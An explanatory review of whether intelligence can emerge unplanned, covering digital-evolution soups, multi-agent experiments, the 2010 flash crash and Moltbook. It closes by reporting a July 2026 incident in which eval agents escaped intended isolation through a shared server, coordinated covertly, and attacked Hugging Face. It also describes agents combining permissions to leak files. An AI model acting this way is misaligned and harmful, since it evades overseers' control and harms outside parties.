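### Avida and the need for easier steps

Avida, a later system, added rewards for computation. In *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003), Lenski, Ofria and colleagues started each population with 3,600 identical copies of a hand-written program. Fifteen of its 50 instructions copied the program, and the other 35 were blank. Each population then evolved for as long as the original program would have taken to produce almost 16,000 generations.

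A program could earn extra processor time by reading two 32-bit numbers and outputting any of nine logic functions of them. The hardest was EQU, which gives a 1 wherever the two inputs match and a 0 wherever they differ, so 1100 and 1010 give 1001. Avida's only built-in logic instruction was NAND, and EQU takes at least five NANDs. The shortest program Lenski and colleagues could write to compute EQU had 19 instructions and couldn't copy itself.

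The two easiest functions each doubled a program's processor time, and EQU multiplied it by 32. These rewards were multiplied together, so a program that performed all nine functions received 2<sup>25</sup>, or about 34 million, times the basic rate for its length.

| Functions that earned a reward | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|
| All nine | 23 of 50 |
| EQU and all but one or two of the simpler functions | 124 of 360 |
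| EQU alone | 0 of 50 |

The populations in the last row failed even though they tested an average of 21.5 million different programs, compared with 12.2 million when every function earned a reward. Both numbers are a tiny fraction of the about 5.6 × 10<sup>70</sup> possible programs of 50 instructions. The simpler functions mattered because selection preserved the code for them, and later mutations could build on it.

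Lenski and colleagues followed one successful lineage mutation by mutation. EQU appeared at the 111th step and depended on 35 instructions, 22 of which the program also needed for simpler functions. The mutation just before it had destroyed the NAND function and cut the program's fitness by more than half. When the researchers reversed that mutation, EQU disappeared.

Nobody wrote the evolved EQU programs, and they differed from one another. However, EQU was a planned result in the same way that a language model's skills are, because the researchers chose it as a target and rewarded it. They anticipated the complaint that they had "stacked the deck" by rewarding the easier functions, and replied that evolutionary theory requires useful intermediate stages. That is a good answer about biology, but an unplanned Internet mind would also need such stages, and nobody would have provided them.

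### Self-copying programs from random code

Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024), in *Computational Life*, used neither an ancestor program nor rewards. They filled a "soup" with 131,072 programs, each a row of 64 random bytes. A byte is a number from 0 to 255, and in their programming language, BFF, ten of those numbers are instructions. In each round, or epoch, the system joined programs in random pairs, ran each joined row of 128 bytes from its first byte, cut it in half and returned the halves to the soup. The instructions could change any byte in the row, so a program could rewrite itself or its partner.

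To detect copying, the researchers measured the entropy of the soup's bytes, or how varied they are, and subtracted the soup's compressed size in bits per original byte. Random bytes have an entropy of 8 bits each and don't compress, so they score about 0. If copies of one program fill the soup, and that program's bytes have an entropy of 5 bits each, the compressor has to store the program only once and the score approaches 5.

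They ran each of four set-ups 1,000 times:

| Set-up | Epochs | Runs in which replicators took over |
|---|---|---|
| Random programs, with a low rate of mutation | 16,000 | about 40% |
| Random programs, no mutation, a fixed sequence of pairings | 16,000 | about 50% |
| Random programs, stopped early | 128 | 0.3% |
| Random programs plus one hand-written replicator, stopped early | 128 | 22% |

The runs that were stopped early show that a working replicator was rarely present at the start. The soup usually took hundreds or thousands of epochs to produce one, although nothing in the system rewarded copying.

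Replicators also arose in variants of the language Forth, in one of them usually within 1,000 epochs, and in the machine code of the Z80 and 8080, two microprocessors from the 1970s. They never arose in SUBLEQ, a language with a single instruction, even after billions of executions. The shortest SUBLEQ replicator the team could write was 60 bytes long, or 25 bytes in a modified version of the language. A particular five-byte sequence comes up by chance about once in 10<sup>12</sup> tries, and a particular 25-byte sequence about once in 10<sup>60</sup>. The odds of getting a replicator are better than this because many different sequences can do the same job, but they still fall very quickly with length. The soup is therefore only partly unplanned, because its builders chose the language it ran.

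### How one of these programs copies itself

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues extracted a replicator from one of their runs. Its working code is `[[{.>]-]`, with the same characters in reverse order at the other end of the program. The program has a read head and a write head, which both start at byte 1. It then repeats a loop of four steps:

1. `{` moves the write head one place to the left. From byte 1, this takes it round to byte 128, the last byte of the partner.
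2. `.` copies the byte under the read head to the position of the write head.
3. `>` moves the read head one place to the right.
4. `]` jumps back to the start of the loop, unless the byte under the read head is zero.

| Pass through the loop | Byte copied | Position it overwrites |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 128 |
| 2 | 2 | 127 |
| 3 | 3 | 126 |
| 64 | 64 | 65 |

After 64 passes, the replicator has overwritten the partner's half of the row with a backwards copy of itself. Because the replicator is a palindrome, the copy is identical to the original. The system cuts the row in half and returns two replicators to the soup.

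Each of them then meets a new partner. If every copy succeeded in every epoch, one replicator would become 65,536, half of the soup, in 16 epochs. Growth is slower because a replicator in the second half of a row doesn't run first, and its partner may damage it. That is why only 22% of the soups with a hand-written replicator were taken over within 128 epochs. Once there are many copies, damage to one hardly matters. Random programs leave no copies, so they disappear. An imperfect copy that can still copy itself competes with the original, so natural selection begins without anyone defining what counts as success.

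### Whether interaction or luck finds the first replicator

The 2024 paper concluded that replicators arise mostly because programs modify themselves and one another, with random mutation playing a smaller part. Members of the same Google team later revised this conclusion. In *BFF*, Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026) used a test that could detect a single replicator before it spread, so they could distinguish a replicator's first appearance from its takeover of the soup. They compared the running soup with randomly generated programs.

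| Method | Average number of programs tested before the first replicator |
|---|---|
| Programs interact in the soup | 5 million |
| Random programs, all byte values equally likely | 29 million |
| Random programs, with the byte frequencies the soup writes shortly before a takeover | 1.7 million |
| Random programs, with half the bytes instructions | 450,000 |
| As above, with the value 64 added to the instructions | 94,000 |

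The value 64 helps because it can place the two heads exactly one program-length apart. Knierim and colleagues also tried mutating programs gradually, which also beat the soup when they used the last of these mixtures. They conclude that interaction is not an unusually powerful way to search for replicators.

The comparison, however, depends on the mixture of bytes. When all byte values were equally likely, pure chance was about six times slower than the soup, and gradual mutation was at least 40 times slower. The faster methods used either byte frequencies taken from a running soup or a mixture chosen by people who knew which bytes were instructions. Interaction may help partly by making useful bytes more common.

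The result makes it easier to believe that replicators can arise unplanned, since a short one needs little more than luck and a suitable language. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) notes that the computer scientist John Koza had earlier found self-replicating programs by random search in another language, Lisp. But the revision also makes it seem less likely that the soup was already building complexity step by step. When Knierim and colleagues blocked the copying steps that would assemble long pieces of code from shorter copied ones, replicators still appeared, though they couldn't take over because spreading requires interaction.

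### Copying is not problem-solving

Programs need very little competence to copy themselves. In one Forth variant, a single byte copies itself into the neighbouring program, and the replicators in 8080 code were two bytes repeated over and over. A newer experiment found that selection for copying can even reduce other abilities.

In *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026) combined a random start with rewards. They divided 524,288 random 32-byte Z80 programs into 32 groups and gave each group a different polynomial to calculate. A program that gave correct answers for three test inputs was up to about three times as likely to be selected for an interaction, but it still had to copy itself during that interaction.

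Over a million epochs, programs evolved that could both copy themselves and solve polynomials. The first successful replicators used all 32 bytes for copying, and as they spread, the number of polynomials solved fell. Later replicators used a Z80 instruction that copies a whole block of memory, which took only a few bytes and left room for arithmetic. When Cicala and colleagues provided the copying, so that programs no longer had to evolve it, the system solved more of the harder polynomials.

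As in Avida, progress depended on easier tasks. Isolated groups got no further than formulas such as 3x + 2. When 5% of pairings drew a partner from the whole population, code from groups with easier tasks reached those with harder ones, and programs evolved to calculate squares and cubes. The researchers had chosen all 32 tasks, but the order in which one solution led to another arose by itself. They acknowledge that the tasks were simple and all of one type, and that 32 bytes leaves little room for complicated programs. Programs also couldn't solve a task together. *Tapes Together Strong* (2026) allows this, and finds that self-replicating programs can settle into strategies that don't destroy their partners, even when they have to earn energy through joint tasks.

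These systems have not yet achieved what artificial life researchers call open-ended evolution, the continuing production of new, adaptive structures with no built-in limit on diversity or complexity. *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* (2025) gives this definition but notes that the field has no full consensus on it. Life on Earth is the standard example. *Prebiotic Functional Programs* (2025) says that evolutionary computation has not matched it, and attributes this to the usual practice of scoring every program against a goal set from outside. Tierra had no such goal and still levelled off, so removing the goal is not enough. None of these systems is known to have produced general intelligence, or anything near it.

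### How the Internet differs from the soup

A soup replicator spreads by overwriting its neighbours, but on an ordinary computer the operating system gives each program its own memory and stops other programs from writing there. Even Network Tierra, which ran over the Internet, kept this protection. Its programs could run only inside the Tierra software that volunteers had installed. If a program tried to move to an address outside the experiment, the software redirected it to the closest address of a participating machine.

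Variation is also rare. Computers copy files almost perfectly, and networks check for errors and resend damaged data. Lenski and colleagues point out that computer viruses copy themselves but need direct intervention to mutate and evolve, whereas Avida's programs mutated whenever copying went wrong. A random change to ordinary software usually does nothing or breaks it, and a broken program crashes or gets replaced. Tierra's reaper also removed faulty programs, but they might already have left descendants.

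The third difference is that a variant of a payroll program that happened to solve a logic puzzle would not be rewarded with more processor time, unless people noticed and chose to run it more. So these experiments don't answer the credit-assignment objection. They show that selection can start on its own, but it then favours whatever gets copied.

The barriers are imperfect. Worms have broken through memory protection many times, and language-model agents that can edit one another's instructions work under conditions slightly closer to those in the soup. These are reasons to watch live systems, since the laboratory results can't show how often anything similar happens there.

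### Whether larger and longer runs would go further

Supporters of the Internet claim can reply that the experiments were tiny. Avida's populations had 3,600 programs, and Network Tierra ran on about 150 machines, though Ray had hoped for thousands. Earth has had something like 10<sup>30</sup> microbes at a time, and for most of the history of life nothing was more intelligent than a microbe. Failure in a small, short experiment is therefore weak evidence about a planet-sized one.

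Work by Cicala and colleagues gives this some support. When they doubled the number of groups to 64, programs evolved that could calculate polynomials up to the sixth degree. But the extra groups also brought extra tasks, and a larger population did not help without them. In another test, they gave a single polynomial the entire population, 32 times as many programs as it had before. Across all 32 polynomials, such populations solved at most 15, all among the simplest. Giving partial credit for near misses made no significant difference. In that system, the obstacle was a shortage of useful intermediate tasks.

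Researchers could test the reply by running a soup with no chosen tasks at several sizes, each perhaps ten times larger than the last, and giving the evolved programs problems that had never affected their survival. The result would convincingly support the reply if the range of problems solved kept growing with each increase in size and random search with the same computing power didn't keep up. Scale would then look like the main thing the earlier experiments lacked. It would not look that way if larger soups only produced programs that copied themselves faster.

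## Experiments with groups of AI agents

Unlike the programs in the digital soups, which had to evolve every ability they had, AI agents can read, write code and make plans before anyone connects them. The patchwork AGI hypothesis of Tomašev and colleagues is about what a network of such agents could do that no single agent could.

### How a patchwork would form

The hypothesis starts from the uneven abilities of current AI models, which may reason at doctoral level about a hard problem and then make an embarrassing mistake on an easy one. Developers make abilities more uneven when they build agents, because the tools and fixed procedures that help an agent in one field can make it worse in others. If agents with different strengths can find one another and pass work along, each task can go to the agent that does it best.

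In the financial report example, each agent is limited partly by the tools it lacks. The agent that gathers filings can search, for instance, and the one that analyses trends can run code. A single agent with a search engine, a document reader and a code interpreter might manage the whole job.

The example relies on a coordinating agent, but Tomašev and colleagues think a patchwork could also form without one. Agents could search directories of other agents, ask them for help directly, or buy the skills they lack. The shared protocols let agents from different companies do this without custom software for each connection. General capability might then build up slowly, or appear suddenly when a better coordinating program arrives and makes good use of existing agents. If connecting agents remains expensive, the network stays sparse and all of this happens later.

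Tomašev and colleagues concede that they are describing a future, large-scale network, not today's collection of agents. Single agents have also improved since they wrote, which leaves less for a network to add. They cited evidence that most models had a "time horizon" below three hours on software tasks. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, that a model completes about half the time. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR, which makes these measurements, put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more.

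### Recognising a patchwork AGI

A network of agents would count as a patchwork AGI if it routinely solved a broad range of tasks that no member could solve alone. Tomašev and colleagues suggest monitoring the hardest tasks that the best coalitions of agents complete, how often new collaborations produce new kinds of ability, and whether stable clusters with heavy traffic form in the network.

The phrase "no member can solve alone" is incomplete without a limit on computing. An agent that fails in ten minutes may succeed in an hour, and six agents working for ten minutes use an hour in total. Unless the group and the single agent get the same amount of computing, the group can appear to have a new ability when it has only had more computing time.

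Some researchers would deny that a network that passed the test was intelligent. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) argue that intelligence means doing "more with less". Physicists, for example, use one inverse square law to describe gravity, electric force and sound. On this view, a large collection of specialists is no more intelligent than a set of calculators.

The philosopher Daniel Kilov (2026), in *Emergence is Overrated*, replies that this standard would exclude most human thought. He cites a 1980 study in which people had to work out how to destroy a tumour with radiation without harming the tissue around it. The solution is to aim several weak rays at it from different directions. Participants had read a story about a general who captured a fortress by sending small groups of soldiers along several roads, but in one experiment only 3 of 15 found the solution without a hint.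 When researchers told people to use the story, all of them solved the problem in one experiment and 76% at least partly solved it in another. Kilov adds that expertise is also narrow, since neurologists diagnose heart cases poorly and chess masters lose most of their memory advantage when the pieces are placed randomly. He concludes that AGI could be an "archipelago of experts", with millions of specialised modules and few connections between them.

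If general intelligence is the ability to do the range of tasks that people do, Kilov is right that an archipelago could have it. But people can also learn new tasks, as when a neurologist retrains as a cardiologist, while a fixed set of modules can't handle a task that none of them covers. A fair version of the test would therefore include tasks that none of the agents' developers had prepared them for.

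### Groups against single agents

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with groups under controlled conditions. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks, and kept the prompts and tools the same. They also gave every arrangement the same budget of reasoning tokens, 4,800 per trial on average. With a few gaps where a model was no longer available, this produced 260 combinations of model, task set and arrangement. The arrangements were:

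- **Single:** one agent does everything.
- **Independent:** several agents work separately, and a final step joins their answers together without comparing them.
- **Centralised:** a coordinator hands out the work and checks what comes back.
- **Decentralised:** all the agents debate with one another until they agree.
- **Hybrid:** a coordinator directs the agents, which can also talk among themselves.

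| Task set | Success rate of one agent | Best group | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% (centralised) | about 55% (independent) |
| Web research | 31.8% | 34.7% (decentralised) | about 21% (independent) |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 66.4% (decentralised) | about 56% (independent) |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 35.0% (independent) | 27.8% (centralised) |
| Fixing software bugs | 52.2% | 51.1% (hybrid) | 44.4% (independent) |
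| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% (hybrid) | 17.0% (independent) |

Using several agents changed results by an average of −0.3% across all the groups and task sets, but that average includes a large gain in finance and a large loss in planning. The small differences on bugs and command-line tasks are weak evidence, because Kim and colleagues used only 20 problems from each of those sets.

The records of individual runs explain the two extremes. To craft a stone wall in Minecraft, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. A centralised group assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check an inventory that all of them could already see, and a third to do the crafting. The extra agents had nothing useful to do, and their messages used up the budget. In the financial tasks, a single agent ran one search after another and did not search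 widely enough. A group could assign regulatory news, company filings and business operations to different agents, and the coordinator then combined their findings.

This is close to the financial report that Tomašev and colleagues imagined. The group's success rate was 28 percentage points higher than the single agent's, but the single agent had the same tools and succeeded about a third of the time. The group therefore made an existing ability much more reliable, which is a weaker result than creating an ability that no member had.

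The budgets described as equal may also have differed. Over all six task sets, single agents and centralised groups succeeded at almost the same rate, 46.6% and 46.3%, but Kim and colleagues report that single agents had about three times as many successes per thousand tokens. This implies that the groups used more tokens in total. If so, the comparison favoured the groups.

Kim and colleagues also found that extra agents tended to stop helping once a single agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time. This is a useful rule of thumb, but it has exceptions. In the office tasks, decentralised groups did better than a single agent that succeeded 62.9% of the time. The statistical evidence for the rule also weakened after the researchers accounted for having only six task sets. If the rule holds, it is a problem for the patchwork hypothesis, because better models would leave fewer tasks on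 which a group has an advantage.

### How errors spread, and how many agents help

An independent group passes its members' mistakes straight into the final answer. Kim and colleagues estimated that independent groups amplified errors 17.2 times, and centralised groups, where the coordinator could catch errors, 4.4 times. These figures measure the extra work caused by coordination failures, estimated from the agents' transcripts, not the number of wrong answers. Independent groups failed on 63% of tasks, only about 1.2 times the single-agent rate of about 53%. The amplification figure did not significantly predict success once the analysis included the other features of each group.

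The kinds of error also differed. In 16% to 25% of cases, single agents overlooked a relevant fact they had already established. Centralised groups did so in 8%. Hybrid groups had the most complex communication rules, and in 12% of cases their agents misread messages, clashed over tasks or lost track of each other's work.

The number of turns needed to finish a task grows faster than the number of agents. A single agent took about 7 turns, and hybrid groups took 44. Kim and colleagues fitted a curve to these figures that predicts about 157 turns for a group of ten. When they tested groups of up to nine agents, Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of Google's weaker models, did best with seven, and decentralised groups of the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did best with fewer.

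*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports a similar pattern for agents that build applications. Each agent used the fewest tokens in groups of about eight, and more in larger groups, as coordination took up more of the work. The title refers to Fred Brooks's book on software projects, which argued that adding programmers to a late project makes it later. These limits apply to groups that work closely on one job. A patchwork might have millions of members but only a handful working on any one task, and the difficulty would then be finding the right ones.

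### Specialists or copies

All the agents in a typical group in Kim and colleagues' experiment were copies of one model with different instructions. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) considers how much such a group can gain from working together. It lists groups of agents as one of four possible routes from human-level AI to superintelligence, along with larger models, new kinds of algorithm and recursive self-improvement. This route starts with agents that are already AGIs, which is the point where the patchwork hypothesis ends. The group would be more capable than any of its members, as a research institute is more capable than any one scientist. It could also have less bureaucracy than a human organisation, because an AGI chief executive could in effect talk to every employee.

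Genewein and colleagues trace the intelligence of human organisations to two sources. People work in parallel, so they get through more than one person could. They also specialise, so together they know more than any one of them does. Copies of an AI model can work in parallel too, and ten copies can read ten documents at once. But telling one copy that it is an accountant and another that it is a lawyer gives neither any knowledge the other lacks. Genewein and colleagues observe that specialisation in today's AI groups is often superficial in this way, and that the gains often come from parallel work. They consider it an open question whether copies of one model can gain more than this.

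The answer matters because coordination eventually uses up the time that parallel work saves, whereas specialisation can build on itself. The resources it frees can support more members and narrower specialities. Genewein and colleagues point out that Einstein could not have worked out general relativity if he had also had to grow his own food.

Kim and colleagues ran a small test of mixed groups on the web research tasks, using 13 combinations of models. Centralised mixed groups did an average of 12.6 percentage points worse than groups made up entirely of the stronger model. Decentralised mixed groups did 2 points better, mostly because of their strongest member. But these were general-purpose models of different strengths. The patchwork hypothesis depends on agents with deep training in different fields, and nobody has settled whether mixing those improves results.

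In *Position*, Liao, Li and colleagues (2026) argue mathematically that such specialists should outperform a generalist. Suppose a model has a single adjustable number. One task goes best when the number is 0 and another when it is 2, and the penalty is the square of the distance from the best value. A model that has to do both tasks settles on 1 and gets a penalty of 1 on each, a compromise that Liao and colleagues call the "Average Trap". Two specialists, one set to 0 and the other to 2, get no penalty.

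They also compare how quickly errors shrink with more training examples. If N is the number of examples, the general model's error falls roughly as N<sup>−1/D</sup>, where D is the number of dimensions needed to describe all the tasks together. For K specialists, it falls roughly as K × N<sup>−1/d</sup>, where d is the largest number of dimensions in any single task. Take ten specialists, with D = 20 and d = 5, and ignore the constants:

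| Training examples | General model's error | Specialists' error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| 1 trillion | 0.25 | 0.04 |

The specialists start out slightly worse than the general model and end up much better. However, the argument assumes that almost every problem reaches the right specialist, and that the general model learns nothing from how the tasks divide up. Both assumptions are doubtful. Real models have billions of adjustable numbers and can distinguish legal questions from chemistry questions. Many also use a "mixture of experts" design, which routes each piece of text to different parts of one network. Specialists might still be cheaper to run, but that is a separate argument.

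### Agreement without a plan

Researchers assembled the groups in those comparisons and told them what to achieve. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) tested whether agents would coordinate without instructions to do so. They used the naming game, a standard model of how conventions form. In each step, the program picked two agents at random from a population of 24, and each chose one of ten letters. Both gained points if the letters matched and lost points if they didn't. Each agent had a record of its last five games but no information that it belonged to a population.

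Every population ended up using a single letter. For three of the four models, this took about 15 rounds across the population. Populations of 200 agents reached agreement about as quickly. The agents had a reason to match their current partner, but nothing rewarded agreement across the whole population, so the agents did not plan that wider agreement. It did not surprise the researchers, who chose the game because both simulations and experiments with people had produced conventions in the same way.

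The choice of letter was less predictable. In games with only two options, the agents showed no significant preference on their first turn, but the population came to favour one letter. Testing single agents on their first move would therefore have missed the bias. In one test, an agent kept its letter 99.4% of the time after a match and switched 97.3% of the time after a failure. By the third game, swapping M and Q in an agent's history no longer simply swapped its choices. After one pair of failures, an agent chose M 84.8% of the time, but with the letters swapped in that history, it chose Q only 45.1% of the time. Asymmetries like this one built up as the agents played.

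Ashery and colleagues also added agents that always played the losing letter. Once there were enough of these agents, the rest of the population switched to that letter. The number needed depended on the model and on how strongly its populations favoured the existing letter.

Barrie and Törnberg (2025) objected that language models may have been trained on descriptions of the naming game, so their behaviour could come from memory rather than emerge from their interactions. In their *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Ashery and colleagues accept that contamination is a real concern but defend their main findings. Memory could explain why agents copy whatever worked last time, but it is harder to see how it could explain a population's preference for M over Q, since the published research gives no reason to prefer either.

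Even if the result is sound, it concerns agreement, not problem-solving. No letter was the correct answer, so a population that settled on Q got better only at matching letters. Conventions can help a group do other things, as a shared language does, but this experiment did not test that. The result shows that a population of agents can acquire a stable habit that its designers did not choose, which is a reason to test populations as well as individual agents.

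### Measuring coordination

Unlike a convention, in which everyone does the same thing, division of labour requires agents to do different things that fit together. Christoph Riedl tried to detect it in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025). Ten agents each proposed a whole number, and the group succeeded if the numbers added up to a hidden target. The agents could not communicate and did not know how many others there were. After each round they learned only whether the total was too high or too low.

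Suppose the target is 253. If all ten agents guess 25, the total is 250, which is too low. If they all guess 26, the total is 260, which is too high. As long as they all make the same guess, the total can only be a multiple of ten. They succeed if three guess 26 and seven guess 25, but nobody can tell them which three should guess 26.

Riedl measured coordination using synergy, which is information that several things provide together but not separately. For example, if a lamp is on only when exactly one of two switches is up, seeing one switch gives an observer no information about whether the lamp is on, but seeing both reveals it. In the guessing game, Riedl measured how well the group's current error predicted its next error and subtracted what each agent's guess predicted by itself. A positive result means that the group as a whole carries information about its future that the agents,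 taken individually, do not.

He ran 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents with each of three prompts. The first contained only the rules, the second also gave each agent a personality, and the third added an instruction to think about what the other agents might do. Synergy appeared with all three prompts, but the evidence comes from analyzing the groups together. Only about 3.5% of the groups passed a significance test individually, no more than chance would produce. With the third prompt, agents settled more often into distinct and lasting roles, and the groups behaved more predictably.

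Even so, the groups given that prompt did not succeed significantly more often than the others. Groups were more likely to succeed when they had both synergy and redundancy (some overlap in their members' information). Riedl found weak evidence that the last prompt improved performance by increasing synergy, and he cautions that he tested only one task.

He also states that the experiment was not meant to show that a team beats a single agent. A team almost certainly would not do so on this task, because the problem the agents were solving existed only when there were several of them. A single agent could find a number between 1 and 500 in at most nine guesses by halving the range each time, and in Riedl's early tests of the ten-agent task, each extra member reduced the odds of success by about 8%.

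*Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) recommends using this kind of measurement more widely, because researchers often attribute a group's good results to emergence without checking. A convincing case of new collective ability would need to show both synergy and better performance. Kim and colleagues' financial groups performed much better than one agent, but possibly just by working in parallel, while Riedl's groups had synergy but no demonstrated advantage.

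### What the agents could do before anyone connected them

The main objection to calling any of this unplanned intelligence is that companies had already deliberately trained the agents to have general ability. Connecting the agents explains only the difference between a group's performance and that of its best member. In the fairest comparison available, that difference was large for one type of task and close to zero or negative for most of the others. If single models keep improving, one of them may become an AGI before any network does, and the patchwork question will then have little bearing on how general intelligence arose.

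*Holos* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how much of a network's ability can come from its parts. It describes a platform built to host millions of agents, from which its designers hope general intelligence will emerge. The platform creates an agent by combining a role, a qualifier and a task, such as a senior analyst who cares about privacy and draws charts of financial reports. The agent is stored as a description in a database until someone needs it, when the platform assigns it an existing language model and a selection of tools. The designers had to add a procedure to stop agents with similar roles from all getting the same tools. The agents differ in their tools and instructions, but their reasoning comes from the underlying language models.

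The reply to the objection is that a combination of agents can still have abilities that nobody tested for. Suppose that one agent can read a company's confidential files but cannot send messages outside, and another can send messages but cannot read the files. Each may pass its safety test, but once connected they can leak the files, even though neither has become more intelligent. A hundred agents form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three, so developers cannot test every combination, and agents from different companies may not be connected until customers use them. The reply works well for single abilities, including dangerous ones.

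General intelligence would require many such abilities, and the network would still need some form of credit assignment to keep the combinations that work. Holos has a system designed for this, in which ratings of finished work influence which agents get the next task. An open network would have to rely on the market instead.

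## What networks of programs and agents have done on live systems

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

Financial markets were among the first places where many programs with rival owners reacted to one another at high speed. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of large US companies, dropped by nearly 1,000 points and then quickly recovered much of the loss. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by staff of the two US market regulators, the CFTC and SEC, explains the event, and MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) includes an edited summary.

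News of the European debt crisis had unsettled the market that day, and buyers were already scarce. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-Minis, which are futures contracts that track the S&P 500 share index. The contracts were worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. It finished in about 20 minutes, whereas the company had taken more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts in an earlier sale handled partly by hand.

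High-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, were probably the first buyers. They rarely hold many contracts for long, so their programs soon began selling too. With few other buyers left, the programs sold the contracts to one another. In about 15 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts but ended up holding only about 200 more than before.

The selling program responded to all this trading by selling faster. For example, if 10,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, it would try to sell 900 in the next. If the other programs then passed the same contracts around until the volume reached 40,000, it would try to sell 3,600, even though no new buyer had arrived.

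The E-Mini fell by more than 5% in four and a half minutes before an automatic safeguard stopped trading for five seconds. CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, credits the pause with giving traders time to enter, change or cancel orders, and the price began to recover shortly afterwards. Meanwhile, many firms' programs for trading individual shares paused automatically because prices had moved too far. Some sell orders were then matched with placeholder quotes far from the market price, and a few shares sold for a penny. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades at extreme prices.

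Nobody designed the crash, though people had designed each program and the safeguard, and the programs needed no collective goal to produce it. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010) used records of individual trades and concluded that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but contributed to it by trading ahead of slower participants. In a later version, they report that the most active of these traders did not change their trading pattern as prices fell, even though the market as a whole was behaving very differently from usual.

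A market normally combines what thousands of traders know into a price, which none of them could do alone. For a few minutes on 6 May, it lost much of that ability. The crash is therefore good evidence that programs can jointly cause something nobody intended, but it is not an example of a network gaining a new capacity.

### Moltbook

Unlike trading programs, which exchange only orders and prices, AI agents exchange text on Moltbook, a social network that opened in late January 2026. It works like the discussion site Reddit, with posts, comments, votes and communities for particular topics, but only agents are supposed to take part. According to *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026), the agents also do other work, for example as personal assistants or programmers.

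The same paper reproduces the site's counts of more than 2.8 million agents, 1.5 million posts and 12 million comments. Even if every post had a different author, about 1.3 million accounts would never have posted. An account is also not necessarily an independent agent. In February 2026, researchers at the security company Wiz reported in *Hacking Moltbook* that the site's database listed about 17,000 human owners for 1.5 million agents, or roughly 88 accounts per owner. They also found that the site had no way to check whether an AI had written a post.

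Researchers disagree about how much people were involved in Moltbook. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) treats it as a society whose interactions involve no human users. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) says only that the site limits direct human participation "at the interface level". A person can still tell an agent what to write, or post through the programming interface that the agents use.

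*The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) tried to detect human intervention from the timing of posts. OpenClaw, the software that runs many of the agents, activates them at regular intervals, so irregular posting suggests that a person has stepped in. By this test, only a minority of active accounts appeared to be autonomous, and none of the widely noticed episodes began with a clearly autonomous account. The test is indirect, since an agent that posts on schedule may still be following detailed human instructions. The number of independent agents on Moltbook is therefore unknown, but it was certainly much smaller than the number of accounts.

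There is some evidence of structure. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) cites research that found highly uneven activity and popularity, as in human online communities. In one cited study, the top 10% of posts received 96.64% of all upvotes, a more unequal distribution than in comparable human systems. But a few posts can attract most of the votes without any lasting relationships between the voters. The site's designers also supplied the topic communities and voting system, so some of the structure was planned.

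Lasting cooperation would require agents to keep returning to the same partners or projects. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) offers two possible readings of its results. The agents may mostly imitate the surface of social media without sustained exchange, or their social behaviour may take a form very different from human conversation. The first reading is simpler because it doesn't assume a form of cooperation that nobody has described.

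*OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* compares Moltbook to Stack Overflow, where programmers answer one another's questions. An agent might learn a useful procedure on Moltbook and use it in its other work. To show this, researchers would need to test agents before and after they used the site. Researchers also can't tell from counts of posts and replies whether the agents as a group solve any problem that the best of them could not solve alone.

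### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 agents at OpenAI did have a common problem to solve. The company was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks in which an agent has to break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and intended to keep them isolated from one another. But they all installed software through the same internal server, and some discovered they could leave messages there.

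OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate: Wijk and Cotra of METR, and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they report that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the main message board between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of the agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

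About 95% of the agents were copies of one unreleased research model, and almost all the others were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already released. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the models ran with reduced safeguards.

ExploitGym's developers had unintentionally included programs that agents could not break into through the specified flaw, an estimated 30% to 40% of the total. The message board began on 8 July, when an agent with one of these impossible tasks posted a request for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

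The next morning another agent arrived with the same task and a much larger computing budget. The first agent gave it a file of notes, and the second agent became a coordinator. While active, it issued roughly a tenth of all assignments on the board, and the agents that received them often delegated parts of the work. In a random sample of 30 agents, 9 had received an assignment that traced back to this coordinator. Other agents coordinated most of the later attack.

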